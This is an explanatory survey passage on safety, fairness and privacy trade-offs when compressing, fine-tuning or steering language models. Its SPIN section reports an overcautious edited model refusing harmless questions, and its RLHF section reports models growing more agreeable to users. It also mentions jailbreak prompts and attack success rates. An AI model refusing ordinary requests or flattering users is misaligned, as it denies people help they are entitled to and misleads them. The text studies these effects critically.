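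The power mean offers a middle course between averaging the properties and looking only at the lower one. For two totals x and y, it is

((xᵖ + yᵖ)/2)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean of the two totals is their ordinary average. Lowering p gives the smaller total more influence. At p = 0, defined as a limit, the power mean is the geometric mean, which ranks options the same way as the Nash product. As p approaches minus infinity, the power mean approaches the smaller total.

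With the original scores, AE is best for every p up to 1. If the fairness scores are ten times as large, the choice of p matters:

| Protected pair | Totals | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 17, 10 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 12.6 | 10 |
| AC | 13, 50 | 31.5 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 13 |
| AE | 10, 100 | 55.0 | 31.6 | 18.2 | 10 |
| CE | 5, 130 | 67.5 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 5 |
| DE | 1, 170 | 85.5 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

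For AC at p = −1, for example, the calculation is 2/(1/13 + 1/50) = 20.6. The engineer would select DE at p = 1, AE at p = 0 and AC at p = −1.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that small changes in p can sometimes lead to very different choices. They therefore compute a small set of options so that, for every p up to 1, at least one option achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible value. In a health programme that could help only some of its members at a time, three policies were enough to guarantee 60% of the best possible value.

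Another compromise is a soft floor, which penalizes low values heavily without forbidding them. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, double any harmlessness reward r below zero and replace any above zero with ln(r + 1). Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 for each. The plain sum is 2 for both, but the transformed sums are −1 and 1.69. In tests on a small model, Gemma 2B, another language model compared responses from a version trained with the transformed sum and one trained with the plain sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the transformed version's responses in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness.

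### Reserved shares and worst-off groups in compression

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, reserve part of the budget for safety when a request looks harmful. Their method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, extends Probe Pruning, which selects channels (columns of a parameter matrix) to skip while the model is running. The method runs a small part of the input through a few layers and compares the activity with stored records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity is closer to the harmful record by a set margin, the method keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels. It then selects the other channels to keep by their general importance.

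Patel and colleagues compared the new method with Probe Pruning and random pruning on Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They used WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, some of which try to get around a model's safeguards. The paper labels two sets of results as Llama's, so one of them presumably belongs to Qwen. In the first set, at a pruning ratio of 30%, the refusal rate was 0.57 with the new method, 0.38 with Probe Pruning and 0.32 with random pruning. In the second, the new method's refusal rate was 37% higher than Probe Pruning's and 61% higher than random pruning's. On Gemma, it was 13% and 48% higher, respectively.

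A model can also raise its refusal rate by turning down harmless requests, but Qwen's accuracy in telling which prompts to refuse rose from 82.0% with Probe Pruning to 85.8%, and the share of harmful prompts it accepted fell from 16.9% to 9.2%. For Llama, that share fell from 31.3% to 25.4% according to the paper's table, but from 35.3% to 21.6% according to its text. The experiments support protecting safety explicitly, but they don't compare reserving a share for safety with adding safety importance to general importance. The method also provides no protection when it fails to recognize a harmful request.

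A reserved share can also consist of extra bits. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) describes a plan that keeps the three layers most important for refusal at 8 bits and reduces the six least important to 2, for an average of 4. The paper could not test whether this plan protects safety, because storing every layer at 4 bits caused no detectable rise in harmful answers.

FairQuant is closer to the worst-off rule, since Woergaard and Selvan score each channel by its largest rescaled importance to any group of patients. Channels with higher scores get more bits. A second version learns the bit-widths during training, with penalties for using more bits and for differences in loss between groups.

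The table shows accuracy on the worst-served group of patients in Fitzpatrick17k, the set of skin images also used to test FairQuantize. FairQuant's learned version used between 4.07 and 4.30 bits on average:

| Network | Full precision | Uniform 4-bit | FairQuant, learned bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 44.1% | 19.0% | 41.5% |
| TinyViT | 50.0% | 2.0% | 48.2% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 47.0% | 40.2% | 46.0% |

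Much of the improvement may come from training, since FairQuant trained the networks for ten more passes through the data and the uniform 4-bit versions got no further training. The results also show why someone might prefer a worst-off rule to a limit on the gap between groups. Uniform 4-bit compression narrowed TinyViT's gap from 12.6 points to 1.9, but only by making the network almost useless for every group.

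### Safe RLHF and its successors

The best-known use of a minimum in fine-tuning is Safe RLHF. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model also learned from labels that classed each response as safe or harmful, so a cost of zero marks the boundary between the two. The minimum can therefore be set at that boundary instead of at an arbitrary score.

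Dai and colleagues wanted to maximize helpfulness while keeping the harmfulness score of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, so they constrained the average score instead and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier during training. After three rounds of fine-tuning, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%.

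An average can hide serious failures. If a measure of harm rises by 1 on 5% of prompts and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.05. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) therefore limits the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse by more than a set amount. In the paper's main tests, the loss on a safe answer may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of examples. At each training step, the method changes the direction of the update as little as possible while satisfying an approximate version of this limit.

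Other successors address whether the constraint holds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee, and aims to meet the constraint with a specified probability. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) concerns the problem seen in the cycle between AB and AE, where the selections meet the floor on average but the final one may not. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) seeks to keep both the final model and every version that interacts with people during training within the safety limits.

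### Can floors do what they promise?

It may be impossible to meet all the floors at once. In the five-group example, no pair has at least 12 points of both safety and fairness, so a rule with those floors selects nothing, and a Lagrange multiplier would keep rising. Defenders of floors can reply that the engineer needs to know this, and that a rule based on a sum would have selected a pair without revealing the problem. The engineer could then ask for a larger budget. Protecting A, C and E gives 14 points of each property but raises the average from 8.8 to 11.2 bits per parameter. If the budget is fixed, the engineer could choose AE, the pair with the smallest maximum shortfall.

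Meeting a minimum for one property can greatly reduce another, even when the minimum is attainable. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on mathematics problems mixed with an equal number of harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers on a safety test from 35.0% to 63.7%. Their constrained method kept harmful answers at 36.0% but reached only 26.7% accuracy. None of the methods they compared achieved both high accuracy and low harm on this task.

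The level of a floor is also as disputable as the weight on an objective. Raising the fairness floor from 5 to 5.1 changes the selection from AC to AE and lowers safety by 3 points. A pair also gets no credit for fairness above the floor, which is hard to defend if stereotyped answers still do harm.

The best argument for a minimum is that other people can understand and check it. *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) limits how much more accuracy any group may lose through pruning than the dataset as a whole. If the limit is 1 percentage point and overall accuracy falls by 2 points, no group's accuracy may fall by more than 3 points. An outsider can verify this by testing the model before and after pruning, but can't tell from a model's behaviour whether its developer chose the right weight for a property in the training objective.

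A minimum set relative to the original model can be too low, because the original may already perform poorly. Before Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the tasks, their preparatory safety training had raised its share of harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6%. Their method then kept the share close to that level, between 77.6% and 79.4%. A developer who wanted a safe model would also need an absolute limit.

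The most serious objection to setting a minimum score on a benchmark is that the score may not reflect how the model behaves elsewhere. Hashemizadeh and colleagues found such a gap even when the new data came from the same source as the training data. They pruned 92.5% of the parameters of a 100-class image classifier and allowed each class to lose at most 2 points more accuracy than the average. The worst-affected class lost 1.6 points more than the average on the training images but 13.8 points more on new images, which was about as bad as the 14.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning.

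A developer can reduce this risk by checking the floor on new data and leaving a margin for chance. To be 95% confident that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 10% of prompts, the developer would need to see harmful answers to no more than about 7% of 300 test prompts. This margin only helps if the test prompts resemble those that users will send. Weighted sums also depend on that resemblance, but reporting that a model "meets the safety floor" may give people more confidence than the test justifies.

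## Separating or repairing the properties so that neither gives way

Sums, fronts and floors help the engineer decide which property to sacrifice when a model can't keep everything, but some of the damage may be avoidable. In the five-group example, an engineer who protects A and E rounds B, C and D, which puts 12 points of safety and 12 of fairness at risk. If further training recovered three-quarters of those points, the model would have 19 points for each property. Without that training, protecting any pair of groups keeps at most 17 points for either property.

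The case for this approach is that many conflicts arise only from how a model stores its behaviour or how someone compressed it. If two properties clash only because they share a few parameters, changing those parameters could remove the conflict. If a compression method harmed safety because its designers looked only at general ability, a short round of training might restore safety. In either case, nobody would need to decide how much weight to give each objective.

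### When fine-tuning for privacy harms fairness

Qian and colleagues report such a clash between fairness and privacy. They took 1,000 safe answers about privacy and 1,000 about fairness from BeaverTails, a collection of sensitive questions with human-labelled answers, and fine-tuned several models on these examples. They then asked the models questions that invite prejudice or seek personal information. Another language model judged the answers, and each model's score is the share of questions it handled appropriately. The fairness score is therefore closer to a test of refusal than to a comparison of how a model treats different groups.

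Each cell in the table gives fairness first and privacy second. SPIN is Qian and colleagues' own method:

| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning on privacy | Full fine-tuning on both | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.668, 0.741 | 0.365, 0.827 | 0.542, 0.790 | 0.750, 0.845 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.623, 0.664 | 0.529, 0.781 | 0.557, 0.779 | 0.634, 0.715 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.550, 0.376 | 0.451, 0.490 | 0.405, 0.530 | 0.578, 0.441 |
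| Llama-2-7B | 0.739, 0.750 | not reported | 0.548, 0.676 | 0.775, 0.843 |

Training on privacy alone raised privacy and lowered fairness in all three models. When Qian and colleagues added an equal number of fairness examples, fairness still ended up below its original level in every model. All four fine-tuning methods they tried lowered both properties on Llama-2, and one of them, ReFT, also lowered both on Mistral and Vicuna.

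Qian and colleagues attribute the losses to parameters that serve both properties and that training pulls in conflicting directions. That explanation fits the privacy-only results better than the mixed ones. If the two properties were competing, fairness should do better when half the examples teach it, but adding fairness examples to Vicuna's training lowered its fairness from 0.451 to 0.405. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, the same addition lowered Qwen2's fairness from 0.558 to 0.445.

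Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may simply have undone some of the models' earlier safety training. Other researchers have found that even slight fine-tuning can do this. Training on fairness alone, or on harmless examples about neither property, would help distinguish the two explanations, but Qian and colleagues report neither experiment.

### How SPIN works

SPIN, which stands for "Suppress the Privacy and faIrness coupled Neurons", involves no training. For each parameter matrix, Qian and colleagues take five steps:

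1. They compute the first-order score of every parameter, once on the fairness examples and once on the privacy examples.
2. They list the parameters with the highest scores for each property. The share is 5 in 10 million for three of the models and 1 in a million for Llama-2.
3. They keep only the parameters that appear on both lists.
4. They spare any that also rank in the same top share for 128 ordinary instructions, to protect general ability.
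5. They set the rest to zero.

Qian and colleagues call these "neurons", but each is a single parameter, one entry in a matrix. They count about 58.7 million entries in each module they edit in Mistral, so each list has about 29 entries, and SPIN can set at most that many to zero.

This tiny change raised both privacy and fairness in all four models. Full fine-tuning on both kinds of data achieved higher privacy on Mistral and Vicuna but reduced fairness. After SPIN, every model's average score on six tests of general ability rose by less than one percentage point.

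SPIN also worked when Qian and colleagues replaced fairness with safety, which they measured on requests for toxic content. Fine-tuning Qwen2 on privacy alone cut its safety from 0.672 to 0.450. SPIN raised safety to 0.719 and privacy from 0.741 to 0.816. Both properties also improved on Mistral and Vicuna, though Vicuna's safety rose only from 0.398 to 0.423.

The results depend on which parameters are zeroed and how many. Zeroing random ones didn't improve both properties, and two pruning scores that don't use gradients gave smaller gains overall. When Qian and colleagues zeroed much more than one in a million of Qwen2's parameters, fairness, privacy and general ability all tended to decline.

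### Why deleting parameters might help

Qian and colleagues justify SPIN with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose the model's internal representation of a fairness question consists of X and Z₁, and its representation of a privacy question consists of Y and Z₂. They show that

I(X, Z₁; Y, Z₂) = I(X; Y) + I(Z₁; Y | X) + I(Z₂; X | Y) + I(Z₁; Z₂ | X, Y).

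None of these terms can be negative, so removing Z₁ and Z₂ can't increase the mutual information, and will reduce it if the last term is positive. Qian and colleagues found, using a statistical measure of dependence, that SPIN reduced the mutual information in the final layer of all four models.

The equation is correct, but it doesn't show that lower mutual information leads to better answers. A useless model with every parameter set to zero would also have no mutual information between the two representations. The measurement is also hard to interpret, because fairness questions and privacy questions don't come in natural pairs. Pairing them at random makes the two representations independent, so their true mutual information is zero both before and after SPIN.

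The importance score also does not predict an improvement, because taking the absolute value discards whether the loss would rise or fall. This may be why SPIN still worked when Qian and colleagues used examples with biased or privacy-violating answers, since the examples only have to reveal which parameters are sensitive.

In other experiments, deletion did harm. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, suppressed neurons associated with truthfulness, and their models did worse on several truthfulness tests. In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), masking neurons that support safety across languages led models to give harmful answers to requests they had previously refused.

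SPIN's gains may simply come from making models more cautious. After SPIN, Qwen2 used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often on both sets of questions. A refusal is an acceptable answer to most of these questions, so a general increase in refusals would raise both scores even if SPIN didn't separate the two properties. When a user asked which ethnic group it considered "backward", the edited model replied that it couldn't discuss political matters.

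Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well just by being sensitive to a topic, and they consider distinguishing this from understanding an open problem. A partial check would be to ask the model harmless questions that mention race or personal data and count the refusals. The paper's tests of general ability are mostly multiple choice, so they would reveal little about this.

Some of the improvement could also come from restoring ordinary chat behaviour. In several of the published examples, the original model continues the user's question before answering it, or never answers it. This can happen when a prompt lacks the markers that tell a chat model where the user's message ends, so the original model might have answered normally if the prompt had been properly formatted.

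### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Qian and colleagues' explanation relies on superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from late 2026, casts doubt on how common this is. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

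*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. But the same neuron could still respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote a Gospel and when it concerns the password cracker John the Ripper.

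Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in another Qwen model had a single role or one dominant role, although some mixed several. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialized modules, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had earlier found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the artificial features that researchers train to replace them.

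These results have drawn some criticism. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them, rising from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. This finding concerns how many neurons a model uses at once and doesn't test the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job.

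This research doesn't test SPIN directly, because it studies neurons, which each depend on thousands of parameters, while SPIN deletes single parameters. But it makes one part of Qian and colleagues' account less likely. If neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts, fairness and privacy probably don't share parameters by accident. They may share them because both depend on the same behaviour, such as declining a request. Changing a neuron that controls only that behaviour could strengthen or weaken both properties together.

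### Protecting shared parameters or deleting them

SPIN deletes the kind of parameter that a summed score ranks highest. Suppose group C in the five-group example had 6 points for each property instead of 4. Its total of 12 would be the highest, so an engineer using the sum would protect it first. An engineer following SPIN might list A, B and C as the top three groups for safety, and E, D and C as the top three for fairness. C is the only group on both lists, so this engineer would set it to zero.

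Both treatments have coincided with safer answers. Al Hakim and colleagues kept 60% of the parameters at 16 bits, and SPIN deletes fewer than one in a million. The two studies also differ in their models, tests and pairs of properties, so their results don't contradict each other. But they show that an engineer can't decide what to do with a parameter just because it scores high for two properties, because the score measures sensitivity, and a sensitive parameter may support both behaviours or obstruct both.

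Keeping the shared parameters preserves the model's original behaviour, whereas deleting them is an attempt to improve it. Neither study compares the effects of keeping, rounding and deleting the same shared parameters in one model, which would be the obvious experiment.

### Repairing safety after quantization

Repair doesn't require the properties to be separate inside the model. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful instructions that a model follows. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 0.3% at full precision. Three methods that combine 4-bit quantization with further training raised it to between 16.9% and 42.3%, even when the training data were harmless conversations. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, was 6.65 before and between 6.40 and 6.71 after, so someone who checked only general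 ability could have missed the damage to safety.

The repair has three parts:

1. Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model. They label the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected, so nobody has to rank answers by hand.
2. They use SNIP, the first-order score, to find the parameters most important for safety. The default is to select the top 60% and to repeat the selection every 1,000 training steps, because the ranking changes.
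3. They train the selected parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

The repaired matrix is

Q = Q⁰ + Quant(M ⊙ AB).

Q⁰ is the quantized matrix, and AB is the update, the product of two matrices learned during training. M contains a 1 for each selected parameter and a 0 for each of the rest, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Quant rounds the update to the same low precision as the rest of the model.

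After training on harmless conversations, the repaired 4-bit Llama had an attack success rate of 1.8%. For Gemma-7B the rate was 10.1%, close to the original 9.2%. General ability changed little. Llama won 69.7% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 71.4% at full precision, and its MT-Bench score rose to 7.14.

Chen and colleagues also varied the share of Llama's parameters that training could change:

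| Share updated | Attack success | Training time (GPU hours) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

Q-resafe restricts the update partly to preserve general ability, but in this test the MT-Bench score was highest when training could change every parameter. The restriction was not necessary for safety either, since ordinary DPO and Q-resafe both reached an attack success rate of 2.4% on a model quantized with QLoRA. It did save time, as DPO took 3.8 GPU hours and Q-resafe took 1.2. The main benefit seems to come from the paired answers.

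The repair was less complete when the training data were harmful. After training on 100 harmful examples, the 4-bit Llama followed 14.1% of harmful instructions with Q-resafe, compared with 81.9% to 95.7% with the other methods. The Q-resafe rate was still far above the original 0.3%.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure fairness. Some of their harmful instructions involve discrimination, but the attack success rate measures only whether a model follows them, not whether it treats social groups equally. The repair could help fairness, because it trains the model to answer more like the original, or it could change fairness without anyone noticing. An engineer could add prompts about social groups to the repair data, but the model would still be trained to match the original's answers, including any stereotypes in them. For fairness, it might be better to have people choose the preferred answers.

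### How far the critical parameters overlap

Safety and fairness should be easier to separate if they depend on mostly different parameters, but direct measurements of the overlap are hard to find. Al Hakim and colleagues don't report it, and Qian and colleagues don't give the size of the intersection that SPIN deletes. That intersection can't be due to chance, since two random lists of 29 parameters from 58.7 million would share an entry only about once in 70,000 tries.

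Some parameters affect almost everything a model does, so an overlap beyond chance doesn't show a special link between two properties. SPIN's fourth step excludes such parameters from deletion only if they are among the 29 or so most important for ordinary instructions, so one that ranked 40th could still be deleted.

Studies of safety and ordinary use suggest how large this common core may be. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports that, across three models and seven languages, 90.8% to 95.1% of the neurons active in harmless tasks were also active in safety-critical ones. These figures don't show how many neurons were active only in the safety-critical tasks. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) compares the top 10% of units for safety with the top 10% for general usefulness in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text. In the attention matrices, the two sets overlapped least in the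 middle layers, so those layers may be the best place to change safety or usefulness without changing the other.

A useful study of the overlap between safety and fairness parameters would need two controls, both of which Li and colleagues use for safety. The first is to compare parameters found with different datasets for the same property, since a small overlap between safety and fairness might otherwise reflect only the choice of examples. The second is to make the comparison both before and after isolating these parameters from those that matter for general usefulness, since a large overlap might otherwise consist mostly of parameters that the model needs for everything.

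### When separation must fail

Separating two properties requires spare capacity. Suppose safety and fairness both depend on a single parameter w, with losses of (w − 1)² and (w + 1)² respectively. At w = 1, the safety loss is zero but the fairness loss is 4. Setting w to zero is a compromise that makes both losses 1. If the model had a second parameter v, and used w for safety questions and w + v for fairness questions, then w = 1 and v = −2 would bring both losses to zero. The model must also be able to tell the two kinds of question apart.

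Compression reduces this spare capacity, and the theorem by Hu and colleagues covers a simple network whose shared layer is too narrow to serve every task fully. The results for Q-resafe are consistent with such a limit. After the repair, attacks on Llama succeeded 1.6% of the time at 8 bits, 1.8% at 4, 5.9% at 3 and 12.4% at 2. Coarser rounding also makes the repair less precise, so lost capacity may not fully explain the increase.

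Cammarata's work on image networks suggests how a shortage of capacity might affect what a model represents. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons that covered broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated ones. A small language model might likewise have one general response to sensitive topics, while a larger model could distinguish a biased question from a request for private data.

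Extra capacity can't help when two properties require different answers to the same request. Suppose an employer gives a model its staff records and asks which employees belong to ethnic minorities, to check whether they receive equal pay. Answering may promote fairness but compromise privacy. Even a model with completely separate parameters for the two properties can give only one reply, so someone still has to decide what it should be.

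## Does improving one property damage another?

An engineer has to weigh safety against fairness only where the two conflict. If a change makes a model fairer without making it less safe, weighted sums, Pareto fronts and floors all favour it. Researchers test for conflict by changing a model to improve one property and then measuring others, and they often find that those got worse. Qian and colleagues, for instance, found that fine-tuning on privacy made models less fair. Such a loss can have any of several causes, and the remedy depends on which.

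### Three explanations for a trade-off

The aims of two properties may really conflict, requiring different answers to the same request, as when an employer asks which staff belong to ethnic minorities.

Alternatively, the properties may compete for capacity. In that case, the model could satisfy both if the budget allowed more parameters, higher precision or more training data.

The third possibility is that the intervention is blunt and changes more than its target. Training a model to refuse anything that mentions religion would reduce stereotyped answers about religious groups, but it would also stop the model from answering questions about the date of Easter. A more precise method could avoid this damage in the same model.

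| Explanation | In a larger model | With a more precise method | Where the damage appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | stays | stays | on requests where the two properties require different answers |
| Competition for capacity | shrinks | may shrink a little | on many requests, and more after compression |
| Blunt intervention | may stay | shrinks | on unrelated tasks too, and in different places for different methods |

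If a model scores higher on privacy and lower on fairness after a single intervention, the two properties may not actually conflict, because another method might have improved both. A researcher would have to rule out such alternatives to show that the conflict is real.

Similar side effects occur throughout machine learning. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan survey them in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023), and suggest that overfitting and memorization cause them. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a model can learn from any one person's data. This tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, because the model has few people to learn their patterns from. More data from those groups would ease the problem, so the conflict seems to come more from scarce data than from incompatible aims.

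### What preference training changed

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran an early test of several properties at once in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They studied Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses from about 100,000 comparisons in a dataset on general helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained it on the comparisons themselves, using either DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

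| Property | What the test measured | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | immoral actions that the model failed to identify | fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO |
| Stereotypes | stereotyped statements that the model agreed with | rose by 150%, from under 0.4 to over 0.8 |
| Truthfulness | accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions | fell by 25% |
| Privacy | personal details revealed after a request to keep them private | rose by 12% |
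| Toxicity | the most toxic of five continuations of a sentence | no clear change |

The results for ethics and stereotypes could both come from a change in how often the model says "yes". In the stereotype test, the model reads 1,152 biased statements and says whether it agrees with each. In the ethics test, it reads 983 immoral actions and says whether each is against human morality. A model that says "yes" more often will do worse on the first test and better on the second, even if its treatment of social groups and its moral judgement stay the same.

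For stereotypes, Li and colleagues similarly suggest that training on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users. Adding morally acceptable actions and statements that contradict stereotypes to the tests would show whether the models had become more biased or only more agreeable.

The damage also came from different stages of training. Bias increased and truthfulness fell mostly after the initial fine-tuning, while privacy leaks increased mostly after PPO or DPO. Toxicity rose slightly in the first stage and fell in the second. Li and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which 5.7% of the preferred responses were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. A model therefore learns some toxic language when it imitates the preferred responses, then learns to avoid it when training compares them with the rejected ones.

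These results suggest that the training was imprecise. The people who compared the responses judged them in general, so the training didn't specifically target stereotypes, truthfulness or privacy. Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and propose finding and removing the training examples that do the most harm. The models were small and had no earlier alignment training, so the size of the changes is a poor guide to what would happen in a current model.

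### Changing a model's emotional tone

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) later found that even an intervention aimed at none of these properties can affect several of them. The study targeted the emotion or personality that a model expresses, using prompts, fine-tuning and direct changes to activations in four models from different families.

Making a model joyful reduced its awareness of privacy, increased its bias and made it easier to mislead with false claims. Making it angry increased toxic language but made it less likely to leak private information. The effect on privacy depended on the intervention, so it would be hard to predict these results by assuming a fixed conflict between two properties.

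Banayeeanzade and colleagues also show that a narrower intervention can work slightly better while doing far less damage, at least to the quality of the text. They changed activations in Llama-3.1-8B either in every layer or in only two middle layers, using directions found in the same way from the same dataset. When they changed every layer, 69.9% of the model's open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion, but the text scored only 1.6 out of 5 for fluency. When they changed two layers, 74.5% of the answers expressed the emotion and the fluency score was 4.3.

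### How SteeringSafety measures side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with *SteeringControl*, a benchmark they later expanded and renamed SteeringSafety for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It tests steering, which changes a model's activations while it is running but not its parameters. The main experiments cover Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

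The 18 datasets cover nine groups of behaviours:

- **Refusal** of harmful requests.
- **Implicit bias**, or stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions.
- **Explicit bias**, or agreement with toxic statements about social groups.
- **Intrinsic hallucination**, in which an answer contradicts or goes beyond a text that the model has been given.
- **Extrinsic hallucination**, in which the model gets facts wrong when answering from memory.
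- **Social behaviours**, such as flattering users, favouring a brand or claiming human feelings.
- **Reasoning**, from school science to expert questions.
- **Epistemic integrity**, which covers common misconceptions and changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it.
- **Normative judgement**, which covers everyday morality and political views.

All five steering methods find a direction among the activations from contrasting examples, such as correct and incorrect answers:

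| Method | How it finds the direction | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (DIM) | subtracts one group's average activations from the other's | removes the part of the activations that lies along it |
| Affine concept editing (ACE) | as in DIM | sets that part to its average in the negative examples |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | as in DIM, with the examples as multiple-choice questions | adds a multiple of it |
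| Principal component analysis (PCA) | takes the direction in which the activations vary most | adds a multiple of it |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | does the same with differences between random pairs | adds a multiple of it |

For each combination of model, method and target, Siu and colleagues choose the settings that work best on a separate set of examples. In the standard version, they reject any direction that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount.

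They then calculate two numbers. With y for a score before steering and y′ for the score afterwards, both between 0 and 1,

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y), over the target behaviours

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²), over the other behaviours.

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, calculated by dividing the change in score by the initial score's distance from 1. This makes sense for a target property, which should move towards 1. It works poorly for a side effect, which can move in either direction. If entanglement were calculated the same way, a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 would count as −2, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.30 would count as only −0.4.

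The effectiveness formula divides by the room left for improvement and the entanglement formula does not, which affects comparisons between targets. On the examples used to choose settings, steered versions of Llama scored between 0.90 and 0.95 for implicit bias but only around 0.1 for extrinsic hallucination. Suppose one method raises a score from 0.90 to 0.92 and another raises a score from 0.10 to 0.12, each with an entanglement of 0.02. Both gain 2 points, but effectiveness is 0.20 for the first and 0.022 for the second. The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, which Siu and colleagues use to compare methods, is 10 for the first and 1.1 for the second. A high ratio for bias and a low one for hallucination may therefore reflect different starting scores.

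The entanglement formula squares each change, which discards its sign, so a model that became more truthful as a side effect would get the same entanglement as one that became less truthful by the same amount. To correct for this, the 2026 version splits the squared total into harmful and beneficial parts.

### Steering against hallucination and bias

The table gives entanglement in percentage points across the three models and five methods, with the harmful share of the squared total in brackets. It leaves out political views because they have no better or worse direction, so the last row covers only everyday morality.

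| Behaviour measured | After steering against hallucination | After steering against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Social behaviours | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Everyday morality | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

Steering against bias barely affected refusal, which is the most relevant result for an engineer who cares about safety and fairness. The change was mostly harmful but averaged only 0.7 points. However, the bias interventions were fairly weak, and a stronger one might have done more damage. Siu and colleagues also tested the reverse case, using an intervention that weakens refusal. It had much larger side effects, above all on social behaviours. Because this intervention reduced safety, the experiment can't show whether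 a safer model would be less fair.

Steering against hallucination mostly made bias worse, but steering against bias reduced hallucination almost as much as it increased it. If the two goals really conflicted, steering against either problem should have made the other worse.

Some of these changes are small. Each social behaviour has about 110 test prompts, so a change of 4 points is only four or five answers. Another language model judges the answers, and Siu and colleagues advise reading the results as trends.

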